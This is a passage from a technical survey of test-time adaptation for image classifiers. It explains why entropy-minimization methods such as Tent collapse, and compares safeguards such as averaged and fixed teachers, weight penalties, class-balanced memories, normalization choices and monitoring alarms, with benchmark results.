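The paper also tests this by dividing each image's entropy loss by the share of recent predictions that went to the same class, so that thousands of images predicted to be geysers no longer outweigh everything else. In heavy fog, the skew then faded over the first 400 batches instead of growing. Over the 15 corruptions at severity 5, average accuracy was 48.8%, compared with 32.2% for Tent and 31.4% for the frozen network. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the change to the loss targeted the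 skew and collapse stopped. The correction assumes that the classes should be about equally common.

For the last stage of the process there is a proof. Suppose every image in a batch has the same top class. An image with entropy H (in natural logarithms) gives its top class a probability of at least e^(−H), and *CAMA* (2026) extends this to the batch:

average probability of the shared top class ≥ e^(−average entropy)

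When all predictions in a batch favor the same class, that class has at least 90% of the total probability at an average entropy of 0.1, and at least 99% at 0.01. As the entropy falls to zero, so does the probability of every other class. Because the proof assumes this agreement, it describes how collapse becomes complete but not how it begins.

### A model of vanishing classes

Under Hoang and colleagues' stricter definition, a classifier collapses when its probability of predicting any of a set of classes tends to zero, although those classes still occur in the data. They also use a simple model to show how a classifier can collapse in this way.

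Their model classifies single numbers. Each of two classes produces numbers from a bell curve, and the classifier stores an estimated mean and variance for each class. It gives every new number the label of the class that makes it more likely. It then treats these pseudo-labels as correct and updates the estimates. For class 0,

new mean = (1 − α) × old mean + α × average of the numbers labelled 0

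where α is a small update rate, 0.05 in their simulation. The variance follows the same kind of rule.

The estimates start out exactly right, and the theory then adds mistakes in one direction. A fraction ε of the numbers labelled 0 really belong to class 1. If the true means are μ₀ and μ₁, the numbers labelled 0 average (1 − ε)μ₀ + εμ₁, so the estimated mean of class 0 moves toward class 1. Let d be the distance that still separates that estimate from μ₁, and p₀ the true share of class 0. Hoang and colleagues' Theorem 1 bounds the change in one step:

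change in d ≤ α × p₀ × (|μ₀ − μ₁| − d / (1 − ε))

The right-hand side is negative, and the estimate must keep moving toward class 1, whenever

ε > 1 − d / |μ₀ − μ₁|

Take means of 0 and 2, variances of 1 and equally common classes. At the start d is 2, so the threshold is zero and any mistakes at all move the estimate. With a constant ε of 20%, the first step shortens d by 0.0125. As d shrinks the threshold rises, and when d reaches 1.6 the threshold is 20% as well. The estimate stops at 0.4. Other constant values of ε give other resting points, and the share of numbers labelled 0 follows from the formula p₀ / (1 − ε):

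| Wrong labels among those for class 0 | Resting point of the mean | Share labelled 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 50% |
| 10% | 0.2 | 56% |
| 20% | 0.4 | 63% |
| 40% | 0.8 | 83% |
| 50% | 1.0 | 100% |

A constant error rate below 50% therefore does limited damage. Collapse requires an error rate that stays above the rising threshold until it reaches 50%, the true share of class 1. By then the classifier labels everything 0, and its single remaining cluster covers all the data. That cluster has mean 1 and variance 2. Of that variance, 1 comes from the spread within each class and 1 from the distance between the classes.

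The simulation gives a reason why the error rate keeps rising, which the theorem does not explain. Hoang and colleagues flipped 10% of the correct labels for class 1 to class 0 at every step. Although this percentage stayed constant, the error rate grew until the clusters merged. If the estimated variances stay equal, moving the estimated mean of class 0 from 0 to 0.4 moves the boundary between the classes from 1 to 1.2. The share of class 1 on the wrong side then rises from 16% to 21%, which adds new mistakes to the flipped labels.

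Without the flips, the classifier stayed accurate. Ordinary mistakes involve numbers close to the boundary, whereas the theory treats mislabelled numbers as typical members of class 1, with an average of 2. In the example, the numbers below the boundary of 1 average −0.17, even with the mislabelled ones included, so the first updates would move the mean of class 0 slightly away from class 1. Producing the failure in this model requires worse mistakes, which Hoang and colleagues added by hand to represent a severe shift or batches with few classes.

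They found a similar pattern in a real network that repeatedly adapted to the corrupted CIFAR-10 images. By the end, it classified almost every animal as a deer and most vehicles as airplanes. Classes with similar features in the source model were the most likely to merge, so it is partly predictable which classes will disappear. This network learned from pseudo-labels generated by a slowly changing average of its own weights, so the comparison with Tent is indirect.

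### Weights that keep growing

In *RDumb*, Press and colleagues analysed Tent's loss on a classifier with two features. A batch normalization layer rescales each feature, and a fixed linear layer adds them into one score. Tent can adjust only the two scales. The classes differ along a diagonal, so raising one scale more than the other rotates the classifier's decision boundary.

A corruption then rotates the data by 20 degrees and adds noise, mostly perpendicular to the direction that separates the classes. With moderate noise, Tent turned the classifier to a direction with high accuracy and stayed there. With much stronger noise (a setting of 25 instead of 4), it passed through the good direction and continued toward the direction of the noise. The wide spread of the noise puts most scores far from zero, so predictions are confident even though the noise is unrelated to the classes. Accuracy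 rose and then collapsed on one fixed set of data, so this failure doesn't require a long stream or changing conditions.

The weights grew in both cases. Doubling both scales doubles every score, which lowers the entropy without changing any predictions. A score of 1 gives an entropy of 0.84 bits, a score of 2 gives 0.53, and a score of 4 gives 0.13. Larger weights can always lower the entropy further, so entropy minimization has no natural stopping point.

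Press and colleagues found the same growth in a ResNet-50 adapted with ETA on the medium-difficulty streams without resets. The adapted weights grew in every layer and kept growing long after accuracy collapsed. But in a close-up of the early part of the run, accuracy collapsed well before the growth became visible. They conclude that penalizing large weights is not enough to prevent collapse.

### How the explanations compare

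In each of these explanations, the loss keeps falling while accuracy drops, but they differ on what goes wrong and on the kind of evidence behind them. The evidence for drifting clusters is a correlation observed in real networks on many datasets. The Gaussian model has a proof, but it applies to pseudo-labels and requires the harmful mistakes to be supplied from outside. The two-feature classifier fails under Tent's actual loss without added mistakes, but it is far simpler than any network in use.

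The Gaussian model eventually stops predicting one of the classes, but the two-feature classifier cannot do so because its data are centred on zero and it has no adjustable shift. It keeps assigning half of the images to each class while its accuracy drops. This counts as a collapse when compared with the frozen model, but not under Hoang and colleagues' definition.

*ZeroSiam* lists two ways a network can lower its entropy without predicting better: making all the scores larger, and aligning them with one dominant class. Only the alignment changes which class scores highest. If the damage on the long streams came from a change in the balance between the weights while their overall size had barely changed, that would explain why weight growth was such a late sign of failure. Entropy minimization probably fails in more than one way. The skew toward a few classes is the best-supported cause,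 since correcting it prevented collapse, but the two-feature example shows that adaptation can fail even when predictions are balanced.

### Warning signs that need no labels

Entropy is a poor warning sign of failure, just as it was a poor guide for choosing settings, because the method lowers it whether adaptation succeeds or fails. Average confidence is hardly better. When Press and colleagues used it to estimate an unadapted ResNet-50's accuracy on 23 datasets, the estimates were off by 26 percentage points on average.

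The share of predictions that go to each class, which Lim and colleagues use to time their resets, is more informative. In the fog example, the problem was visible before the first update, because the model labeled a quarter of the photographs as geysers. But this measure gives false alarms when the true mix of classes changes, and it would miss a failure like that of the two-feature classifier.

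Measuring drift directly requires stored averages of the training features, which can't be used in many settings. Another option is to track the size of the gradients. In *Adapt in the Wild*, Niu and colleagues connect collapse with test images that produce large gradients, but they found filtering by gradient size impractical, so they skip images with high entropy instead.

The clustering account suggested one more sign to Press and colleagues, the number of predictions that change during adaptation. If the images are well clustered from the start, tightening the clusters should change few labels. They record the model's predictions on 1,000 test images, adapt for 1,000 steps, and find the images whose predicted class has changed. Each change counts in proportion to the image's original confidence rank, from 0 for the least confident to 1 for the most. If the total is x, the estimated accuracy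 in percent is

0.00036x² − 0.32x + 75.66

If no predictions change, the estimate is 75.7%. If 400 predictions change and their average rank is 0.4, x is 160 and the estimate is 33.7%. Over the 23 datasets, the estimates were off by 5.75 points on average, compared with 8.2 for the best earlier method. The largest error was 21.6 points, on ImageNet-A. Fitting the formula required labelled images, but these came from other datasets.

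The count estimates how accurate the model was before it adapted, so it indicates how hard the images are, not whether adaptation is helping. A model has to change at least a tenth of its predictions whether its accuracy rises from 40% to 50% or falls from 40% to 30%. Comparing its predictions with those of the frozen model has the same limitation, since a disagreement doesn't show which model is right.

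Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, built an alarm that detects when an adapting model's error rate has risen too far. They keep 1,000 labelled images from the original data. After every update, they use these to find the level of uncertainty that best separates the current model's wrong answers from its right ones. They then take the share of test images above that level and subtract the share of original images that were above it even though the source model classified them correctly. If these shares are 60% and 8%, the error rate on the test images is at least about 52%. The alarm goes off when this lower bound, after a margin for chance, exceeds the source model's error rate on its original data by a chosen tolerance. They set the guaranteed limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm at 20%.

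Schirmer and colleagues tested the alarm on a collapse by running Tent on mildly noisy images with a learning rate that was far too high. Within a few steps the model gave every image the same class, and the alarm went off shortly afterwards. Updating the uncertainty level is essential because a collapsed model can be confident about everything, while the labelled images show that its confident answers are now wrong. When they simply used the model's uncertainty as an estimate of its error, on gradually increasing noise, they missed the rise in error in all but one case.

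The alarm compares the adapted model with the source model's performance on familiar data, so it does not specifically detect collapse. Under heavy Gaussian noise it went off within 25 steps for every adaptation method tested, and it would do so even where adaptation improved on the frozen model. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that its delay may be too long where late detection has serious consequences. The guarantee depends on uncertainty continuing to separate right answers from wrong ones about as well as the method assumes. This assumption held in nearly all their experiments, but checking it requires labels for the test images.

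## Averaged teachers, weight penalties and a fixed teacher

Pseudo-labels and entropy both depend on the predictions of the model being trained, so one bad update worsens the training signal for the next. From 2022 on, researchers tried to stop these errors from building up by using a steadier source of labels or limiting how far the weights could move. Most of these methods did well in the tests their designers chose, but several failed when other researchers ran them for longer.

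### CoTTA and the averaged teacher

Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, split the model into a student and a teacher. (Their lead author is not the Wang of the Tent paper.) Both start as copies of the source model. Only the student takes gradient steps, and the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's:

new teacher weight = 0.999 × old teacher weight + 0.001 × student weight

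The method, CoTTA, handles each batch as follows:

1. The teacher predicts class probabilities, which are also the output. If the source model is unsure about an image, CoTTA averages the teacher's predictions over 32 randomly altered copies of it, with changes such as blur, noise and shifted colours.
2. The student takes a gradient step toward the teacher's probabilities.
3. The teacher moves slightly toward the student.
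4. Each of the student's weights has a 1% chance of returning to its source value.

A weight therefore goes about 100 steps between restorations on average. Because the restorations limit drift, CoTTA trains all the weights, whereas Tent trains only the scales and shifts.

The first tests ran through the 15 corruptions at severity 5 without resets. These are the error rates in percent:

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
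|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 43.5 | 46.4 | 82.4 |
| Re-estimated batch statistics | 20.4 | 35.4 | 72.1 |
| Tent | 20.7 | 60.9 | 66.5 |
| CoTTA | 16.2 | 32.5 | 63.0 |

On CIFAR-10-C, the averaged teacher alone had an error of 18.3%. Adding the altered copies reduced it to 17.4%, and adding random restoration reduced it to 16.2%. Tent with a reset before every new corruption had an error of 18.6%, so the averaged teacher alone did about as well without needing to know when to reset. Wang and colleagues also noticed that without random restoration, performance still deteriorated along the stream. Errors were building up even though an averaged teacher supplied the labels.

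In the CoTTA paper's longest test, a segmentation network trained on clear-weather driving scenes was run on images of fog, night, rain and snow, and the sequence was repeated for ten rounds. CoTTA scored 70.9 in fog in the first round and 70.8 in the tenth, while Tent fell from 69.0 to 61.8. The frozen network scored 69.1 in fog in every round. The whole test had 16,000 images, while the streams on which CoTTA later fell below the frozen model had 7.5 million each.

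### Filtering images and penalizing changes

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, kept Tent's entropy loss but applied it to fewer images. Their method ETA skips an image if the entropy of its prediction is above a threshold, set at 0.4 times the highest possible value. With 1,000 classes and natural logarithms, the threshold is 2.76. Below it, an image counts in proportion to

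e^(threshold − entropy)

so a prediction with an entropy of 1.76 counts 2.7 times as much as one just under the threshold.

ETA also skips repetitive images. It keeps a running average of the predictions it has recently trained on and skips any image whose prediction is too similar to that average. If a convoy of lorries passed the street camera, for example, ETA would skip many of the lorry images.

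Under the heaviest Gaussian noise on ImageNet-C, Tent had an error of 71.6%. Skipping uncertain images reduced it to 65.7%. Skipping repetitive images as well reduced it only slightly further, to 65.0%, but mostly saved computation, because only 19,121 of the 50,000 images then needed gradient computations.

Niu and colleagues argued that uncertain predictions give unreliable gradients. They found that training on the most uncertain images could hurt and that the confident ones contributed more. With the same type and severity of noise, Press and colleagues later found in *The Entropy Enigma* that removing the most confident images made little difference. Filtering out uncertain images may therefore help mainly by excluding harmful ones, whether or not the remaining predictions are correct.

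EATA adds a weight penalty to ETA:

penalty = strength × sum of [importance × (weight − source weight)²]

A weight's importance is its average squared gradient on images like the training data, with the source model's own predictions as labels. Krause and colleagues had also used training gradients to decide how strongly to pull each weight of a language model back toward its trained value. Niu and colleagues report that 500 unlabelled images are enough to compute the importances on ImageNet-C, but someone has to find images that resemble the original data.

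At first the penalty seemed to matter mainly for preserving accuracy on earlier conditions. When the model was reset between corruptions, the average error on ImageNet-C at severity 5 was 57.4% for Tent, 51.9% for ETA and 52.2% for EATA. EATA's error was nearly the same without resets, at 52.0%, and its accuracy on clean photographs stayed close to the original model's.

The penalty made results 0.3 points worse on these short streams, but it mattered much more on the long streams that Press and colleagues used. At medium difficulty, EATA stayed about twice as accurate as the frozen model, while ETA collapsed. ETA did better when Lim and colleagues reran it.

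### The same conditions, twenty times

*Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios* (Yuan, Xie and Li, 2023) introduced RoTTA, a method for streams in which images of the same class tend to arrive together. Like CoTTA, it uses an averaged teacher, but the student trains on a memory of 64 images, balanced across the predicted classes and weighted toward recent and confident ones. RoTTA also normalizes with slowly changing statistics instead of the current batch's. On one pass through CIFAR-10-C with the images ordered this way, its error was 25.2%, compared with 43.5% for the frozen network and 83.2% for CoTTA.

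Hoang and colleagues then repeated the 15 corruptions 20 times, again with images of the same class arriving together. For CIFAR-10-C, this made a stream of three million images. The table gives percentage error rates for selected visits, including those for their own method, PeTTA.

| Visit | RoTTA, CIFAR-10-C | PeTTA, CIFAR-10-C | RoTTA, ImageNet-C | EATA, ImageNet-C | PeTTA, ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
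| 1 | 24.6 | 24.3 | 68.3 | 60.4 | 65.3 |
| 3 | 29.6 | 22.6 | 61.8 | 65.4 | 59.8 |
| 6 | 42.8 | 22.5 | 75.4 | 84.2 | 59.6 |
| 7 | 46.2 | 22.3 | 82.7 | 88.7 | 59.8 |
| 20 | 70.3 | 23.0 | 99.6 | 99.0 | 60.2 |
| Frozen model | 43.5 | 43.5 | 82.0 | 82.0 | 82.0 |

RoTTA's error exceeded the source model's on the seventh visit on both benchmarks. On ImageNet-C, its error fell until the third visit, so a test of three visits would have made it look safe. EATA's error exceeded the source model's on the sixth visit, despite its weight penalty. The order of the images probably contributed a good deal to EATA's rise in error, because EATA stayed far more accurate than the frozen source model in a later test that repeated ImageNet-C 20 times without grouping images by class.

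PeTTA builds on RoTTA and tightens control as the features drift. For each class, it keeps a running average of the features of images it assigns to that class and compares this with the average in the source data. It measures the distance between the two relative to each feature's usual spread and turns it into a drift score:

drift = 1 − e^(−squared distance)

The drift score, averaged over the classes predicted in a batch, sets the strength of a weight penalty and the speed of the teacher:

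penalty strength = drift × 10

teacher's update rate = (1 − drift) × 0.001

At a squared distance of 0.1, the drift score is about 0.1, so the penalty is weak and the teacher moves at nine tenths of its full rate. At a squared distance of 2, the score is 0.86, so the penalty is about nine times as strong and the teacher moves at less than a seventh of its full rate.

PeTTA also has an anchor loss, which penalizes the student when its predictions differ from those of the frozen source model. This loss accounted for most of the reduction in error. Over 20 visits to ImageNet-C, the average error was 93.4% with neither the weight penalty nor the anchor loss, and 92.5% at best with a weight penalty of constant strength. The anchor loss alone reduced it to 68.1%, and the full method reduced it to 60.5%.

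The drift score requires the mean and variance of each feature for every class in the source data. Hoang and colleagues assume that a user without the training set can estimate these from a few unlabelled images taken under the original conditions. For the street camera, these would be clear-weather images. They acknowledge that such penalties are not guaranteed to stop errors from building up.

Results conflict on streams with continuously changing corruptions. Hoang and colleagues report an average error of 64% for PeTTA, against 83% for the frozen model and 75% for periodic resets. Sójka and colleagues, who ported PeTTA's original code to their own test framework, measured an error of 86.6% on a medium-difficulty stream, slightly worse than the frozen model. The cause of the difference is unclear.

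### A teacher that never changes

PeTTA compares its student with both a moving teacher and a frozen one. Sójka and colleagues tested the frozen teacher alone. They used only the loss functions from two methods, leaving out safeguards such as CoTTA's random restoration. The consistency loss, from CoTTA, trains the student to match the teacher's predictions on altered copies of the input. The contrastive loss comes from AdaContrast. All the adapting models re-estimated their batch statistics. The figures are the student's accuracy in percent.

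| Loss and teacher | ImageNet-C, 1 pass | ImageNet-C, 20 passes | Continuously changing corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (source model) | 18.0 | 18.0 | 16.8 |
| Consistency, averaged teacher | 27.3 | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| Consistency, fixed teacher | 28.8 | 31.3 | 27.2 |
| Contrastive, averaged teacher | 35.5 | 22.1 | 5.8 |
| Contrastive, fixed teacher | 35.4 | 36.9 | 31.8 |

The choice of teacher hardly matters over one pass. Over 20 passes, the student ends up far below the source model with the averaged teacher and consistency loss, but stays well above it with the fixed teacher.

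The formula for the average explains the delay. Every step multiplies the original weights' share of the teacher by 0.999, so after n steps it is 0.999ⁿ:

| Steps | Share of the original weights |
|---|---|
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 2,344 (one pass through CIFAR-10-C in batches of 64) | 10% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% |

Past students make up the rest. A factor of 0.9999 only stretches the schedule tenfold, leaving 61% after 5,000 steps and 0.7% after 50,000.

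Averaging smooths out brief errors but does not stop a steady drift. If the student moves by the same small amount at every step, the teacher eventually moves at the same speed, 999 steps behind. The student also started from the original weights, so their 0.7% share of the average does not mean that the teacher has lost nearly everything it had learned. But averaging does not move the teacher back toward those weights once the student has gone wrong. CoTTA's random restoration does move the student back toward them, but the complete method still scored only 8.3% on the continuously changing corruptions.

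A fixed teacher also gives wrong labels, but the student's mistakes cannot make its labels worse. Sójka and colleagues tracked the share of images that the source model classified correctly but the adapted model did not. This share stayed level when the teacher was fixed and rose in most of the experiments with an averaged teacher.

It is less clear how much the student learns from a fixed teacher. Re-estimating the batch statistics without any gradient steps scored 31.4% over the 20 passes in batches of 64 and 27.3% on the changing corruptions. Adding the consistency loss with a fixed teacher did not improve these scores. That makes sense, because the student learned to match the fixed teacher, which is itself the source model with re-estimated statistics. The contrastive loss added about five points on each benchmark.

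### Results with the complete methods

Sójka and colleagues also kept the teacher fixed in four complete methods. The table below shows three of them. The first four columns cover 20 passes through each benchmark in batches of 64, and the last covers one long stream without repetition. ImageNet-R and DomainNet test models on artwork instead of corrupted photographs.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | DomainNet | Changing corruptions |
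|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 56.5 | 18.0 | 36.2 | 54.7 | 16.8 |
| Re-estimated batch statistics | 79.1 | 31.4 | 39.6 | 54.4 | 27.3 |
| AdaContrast, averaged teacher | 81.8 | 18.8 | 26.5 | 61.7 | 2.4 |
| AdaContrast, fixed teacher | 85.4 | 40.4 | 38.1 | 64.4 | 23.6 |
| CoTTA, averaged teacher | 56.0 | 52.8 | 50.5 | 45.6 | 8.3 |
| CoTTA, fixed teacher | 68.3 | 35.4 | 39.5 | 56.0 | 26.3 |
| RoTTA, averaged teacher | 82.3 | 13.2 | 43.4 | 50.3 | 1.1 |
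| RoTTA, fixed teacher | 79.7 | 32.9 | 39.7 | 56.6 | 21.7 |
| EATA | 61.6 | 43.3 | 49.2 | 61.9 | 36.3 |
| ETA, reset every 1,000 steps | 81.1 | 41.7 | 47.5 | 59.0 | 37.0 |

The four methods, five benchmarks and two batch sizes gave 40 cases. In 21 of them, accuracy with an averaged teacher was at least a point below the frozen model's. With a fixed teacher this happened in three cases, all with batches of only ten images.

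The fixed teacher prevents collapse much more reliably than it improves accuracy. In batches of 64, re-estimating the statistics gave an average accuracy of 46.4% over the five benchmarks. With a fixed teacher, CoTTA and RoTTA averaged slightly less, at 45.1% and 46.1%, and AdaContrast averaged more, at 50.4%. Periodic resets reached 53.3%. In batches of ten, where the statistics are noisier, AdaContrast with a fixed teacher had the highest average of any method tested, at 48.8%.

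### What a fixed teacher costs

In a single pass with batches of 64, fixing the teacher lowered CoTTA's accuracy from 82.2% to 68.6% on CIFAR-10-C and from 36.8% to 31.7% on ImageNet-C. RoTTA lost 4.2 points on CIFAR-10-C and 1.8 on ImageNet-C, while AdaContrast's accuracy changed by no more than 0.3 points on any of the four benchmarks tested.

Sójka and colleagues attribute these losses to slow adaptation. That cannot fully explain CoTTA's result on CIFAR-10-C, because re-estimating the statistics alone gave 79.2% accuracy. The student's updates must have lowered accuracy, probably because the learning rate was too high. When the researchers used test labels to choose the rate for the 20-pass test, CoTTA's accuracy with a fixed teacher rose from 68% to 79.2%. At ten times the default rate, it fell to 51.9%, below the frozen model, so CoTTA can collapse even with a fixed teacher.

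In some cases the averaged teacher was also much better over 20 passes. CoTTA's accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 36.8% on one pass to 52.8% over 20, compared with 35.4% for the version with a fixed teacher. Some of that rise may come from seeing the same images repeatedly, since CoTTA did badly on the long stream without repetition. Sójka and colleagues expect CoTTA to collapse eventually on ImageNet-C as well, because it misclassified more and more images that the source model had classified correctly.

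They also tried a compromise, letting the teacher learn for one pass and then fixing it. CoTTA then scored 45.0% on ImageNet-C, almost ten points more than with a teacher fixed from the start. On DomainNet the same schedule gave 49.1%, below the frozen model. A user without labels would have no obvious way to choose when to stop updating the teacher.

### Recent methods that keep a moving teacher

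Other researchers have continued to develop moving teachers. *Learn Faster and Remember More* (2025) proposes an averaged-teacher method meant to balance learning new conditions with keeping what the model already knows. *SloMo-Fast* (2025) combines a fast teacher with a slow one and finds the pair more robust than either alone. It also reports stable accuracy when conditions recur in both short and long cycles. This is encouraging, but it does not establish that accuracy would last through 20 or 100 repetitions.

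*One Pool Is Not Enough* (2026) challenges the case for a fixed teacher more directly. It divides PeTTA's memory into several clusters of images and repeats Hoang and colleagues' test. Over 20 visits to CIFAR-10-C, its average error was 20.4%, compared with PeTTA's 22.8%, and its performance showed no sign of decline. On CIFAR-100-C, its error fell from 33.8% to 32.5% over the course of the visits. A teacher can evidently keep changing for that long without collapse, at least when PeTTA's anchor loss ties the student to the frozen source model.

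However, including a frozen model does not always protect a moving teacher. TRIBE, which Hoang and colleagues also tested, uses the source model as a third network alongside the student and teacher. It had the lowest average error on CIFAR-10-C, at 17.5%, but on ImageNet-C its error rose from 63.6% on the first visit to 99.9% on the last.

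## Small, sorted and poisoned batches

Most tests of Tent and its successors shuffle the images, so every batch holds a mixture of classes. A street camera may record only lorries for ten minutes, or send its images to the classifier one at a time. Many adaptation methods compute each prediction partly from the other images in the batch, so their accuracy depends on which images arrive together. For the same reason, someone who can add images to a batch can change the predictions for other people's images.

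### How one image affects another

Re-estimated batch statistics affect a prediction immediately, because an image's normalized values depend on the other images in its batch. Suppose one feature of the camera's classifier responds to wheels, with values of 1, 2 and 3 on three pedestrians and 5, 6 and 7 on three cyclists.

| Batch | Mean | Pedestrians after normalization | Cyclists after normalization |
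|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 4 | −1.39, −0.93, −0.46 | 0.46, 0.93, 1.39 |
| Pedestrians only | 2 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | none |
| Cyclists only | 6 | none | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |

After normalization, every cyclist in the mixed batch is above zero and every pedestrian is below it. The other two batches become identical, so the later layers can't use this feature to tell cyclists from pedestrians. Subtracting the batch mean removes whatever the whole batch has in common, which was the effect of the weather in the earlier fog example and is the class here. Statistics from a balanced training set would have kept the two groups apart.

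A batch of one image always has the same problem. An image classifier computes each feature at many positions, so it can still calculate a mean from one image. But subtracting that mean sets the feature's average to zero, so a feature that detects wheels has the same average whether the image is full of wheels or has none.

A gradient step changes the weights, so it also affects how later images are classified. In the earlier example with one adjustable shift, pedestrians pushed the shift up, cyclists pushed it down, and in light fog the two balanced at the right place. If only pedestrians arrive, nothing pushes the shift back down, so it rises with every step. If pedestrians start with a score of 3 and cyclists with −3, as in clear weather, the classifier labels cyclists as pedestrians once the shift has risen by more than 3.

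### Videos and sorted photographs

*Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation* (Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues, 2022) showed this second kind of failure on a stream sorted by class. Entropy minimization lowered entropy at all three learning rates tested, but accuracy collapsed at two of them.

Boudiaf and colleagues then built 12 validation streams from ImageNet photographs, some corrupted and some not, in random or grouped order, with equal or very unequal numbers of images per class. The best settings for Tent on one stream could leave its accuracy 66 points below the frozen model's on another. A user does not know which kind of stream is coming, so they gave each method the single combination of settings with the best average over all 12. They tested the methods on seven new streams. Four were in random order, one had photographs sorted by class, and two had frames from video collections,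 with each video's frames kept together. The table gives each method's average accuracy in percent over the seven streams, with images processed in batches of 16.

| Method | ResNet-50, original release | ResNet-50, another release | Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 52.1 | 53.4 | 67.7 |
| Re-estimated batch statistics | 49.3 | 50.4 | not reported |
| Pseudo-labels | 52.2 | 45.5 | 69.9 |
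| Tent | 49.7 | 28.5 | 54.0 |
| LAME | 55.7 | 57.7 | 71.2 |

All the settings came from the first network. The second has the same design and differs only in small training details, but Tent fell 25 points below the frozen model there.

LAME is Boudiaf and colleagues' own method. It leaves the model unchanged and corrects only its outputs. For each image, it finds the images in the batch with the most similar features and computes

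new probability of a class ∝ model's probability × e^(sum of the neighbours' probabilities for that class)

It repeats this until the probabilities settle. If the model gives a blurred figure a 45% probability of being a pedestrian, and its three neighbours each have a 90% probability, the first round raises the figure's probability to 90%.

On the grouped streams, LAME improved on the frozen model by 6.7 points on average, and by up to 15 on the sorted photographs. It did not help on shuffled streams with equally common classes, where at worst it lost about half a point. Batch size probably explains much of this difference. In a shuffled batch of 64 images from 1,000 classes, an image has only about a 6% chance of sharing its class with at least one other, whereas in a sorted batch its neighbours nearly always belong to the same class.

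LAME therefore works best in the conditions that hurt Tent most. It keeps nothing from one batch to the next, so it cannot deteriorate over a long stream, but it also cannot gradually adapt to a lasting change such as fog. It takes about half the time and memory of methods that update weights. ROID, which does update weights, includes a related correction. According to the survey *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023), it uses the average prediction in each batch to correct for an uneven mix of classes, and smooths that average so that the correction favors no class when the batch looks balanced.

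### Normalizing each image separately

Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *NOTE*, tried to keep the benefits of adaptation on grouped streams. They reordered CIFAR-10-C so that images of the same class tended to arrive together, and sorted ImageNet-C completely. They also used two kinds of naturally ordered recordings: driving scenes with artificial rain, and accelerometer data from people going about their day. The figures are percentage error rates for batches of 64.

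| Method | CIFAR-10-C, shuffled | CIFAR-10-C, grouped | ImageNet-C, sorted | Driving | Accelerometers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 42.3 | 42.3 | 86.1 | 12.3 | 62.6 |
| Re-estimated batch statistics | 21.6 | 73.4 | 96.9 | 35.4 | 68.6 |
| Tent | 18.8 | 76.4 | 96.9 | 39.6 | 64.1 |
| CoTTA | 17.8 | 75.5 | 97.0 | 35.4 | 68.7 |
| LAME | 44.1 | 36.2 | 82.7 | 11.3 | 61.0 |
| NOTE | 20.1 | 21.1 | 80.6 | 10.9 | 51.0 |

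Re-estimating the statistics was the only step that never caused a collapse on long, well-mixed streams, but it causes most of the increase in error on grouped streams. On the driving scenes, re-estimation alone raised the error from 12.3% to 35.4%, and Tent's entropy steps added only about four points more.

NOTE changes the normalization and the choice of images for the update. It normalizes with the training statistics, but corrects a feature's training mean if the feature's mean within the current image differs from it by more than chance would explain. Suppose a feature has a training mean of 4 and a tolerance of 1. For an image with a mean of 4.8, NOTE still subtracts 4. For an image with a mean of 7, it subtracts 6, so the feature stays 1 above average instead of dropping to zero. NOTE corrects the variance in a similar way, also without using other images in the batch.

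NOTE keeps a memory of 64 images for its entropy steps and balances it across the predicted classes, an idea that RoTTA also used. When a new image's predicted class is not the most common in the memory, the image replaces one from the most common class. A long run of lorries therefore cannot fill the memory as long as the model still recognizes other classes when they appear.

On grouped CIFAR-10-C, the new normalization alone reduced the error from 42.3% to 24.6%, the balanced memory alone reduced it to 27.5%, and the two together reduced it to 21.1%. NOTE's lead over the frozen model on the driving scenes is smaller than the variation between runs, but it gains 11.6 points on the accelerometer data. Its normalization layers have to be in place during the original training, so NOTE cannot adapt a network that was trained without them.

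### Group and layer normalization

Some existing networks never use batch statistics. Group normalization, which Sun and colleagues used for their rotation experiments, normalizes groups of features within a single image. Layer normalization, the usual choice in Transformers, also works within a single input but normalizes all the features of a layer together.

In *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, Niu and colleagues compared such networks with an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C at severity 5. They sorted the images by class, mixed all 15 corruptions, or supplied one image at a time. Batch statistics work poorly on mixed corruptions because an average over foggy and noisy images fits neither. The figures are accuracy in percent. SAR is Niu and colleagues' own method.

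| Network and method | Sorted classes | Mixed corruptions | One image at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch normalization, frozen | 18.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| … Tent | 2.1 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| … EATA | 0.9 | 26.8 | 0.1 |
| ResNet-50, group normalization, frozen | 30.6 | 30.6 | 30.6 |
| … Tent | 22.0 | 13.4 | 21.5 |
| … EATA | 31.6 | 38.1 | 36.5 |
| … SAR | 37.2 | 38.3 | 34.5 |
| Vision Transformer, layer normalization, frozen | 29.9 | 29.9 | 29.9 |
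| … Tent | 47.3 | 16.5 | 47.7 |
| … EATA | 49.9 | 55.7 | 46.6 |
| … SAR | 58.0 | 57.1 | 56.3 |

With batch normalization and single images, Tent and EATA scored 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes. Group and layer normalization prevented this but did not make entropy minimization safe. With group normalization, Tent stayed below the frozen network on all three streams. With the Transformer, Tent gained over 17 points on two streams but failed on mixed corruptions, possibly in part because that stream had 750,000 images instead of 50,000 per corruption. On the same mixture at severity 3, Tent raised the Transformer's accuracy from 53.8% to 70.2%.

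Niu and colleagues noticed that as a model began to collapse, its gradients suddenly grew much larger and then shrank almost to zero. Simply capping the size of the gradients did not work well. A tight cap left almost no improvement, and a looser one failed to prevent the collapse. SAR uses other safeguards:

- Like EATA, it skips images whose predictions have high entropy.
- It looks for weights where the entropy is insensitive to small changes. It finds the small weight change that would raise the entropy most, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the actual weights. A bad update then does less harm.
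- It restores the source weights when the running average of the entropy becomes suspiciously low.

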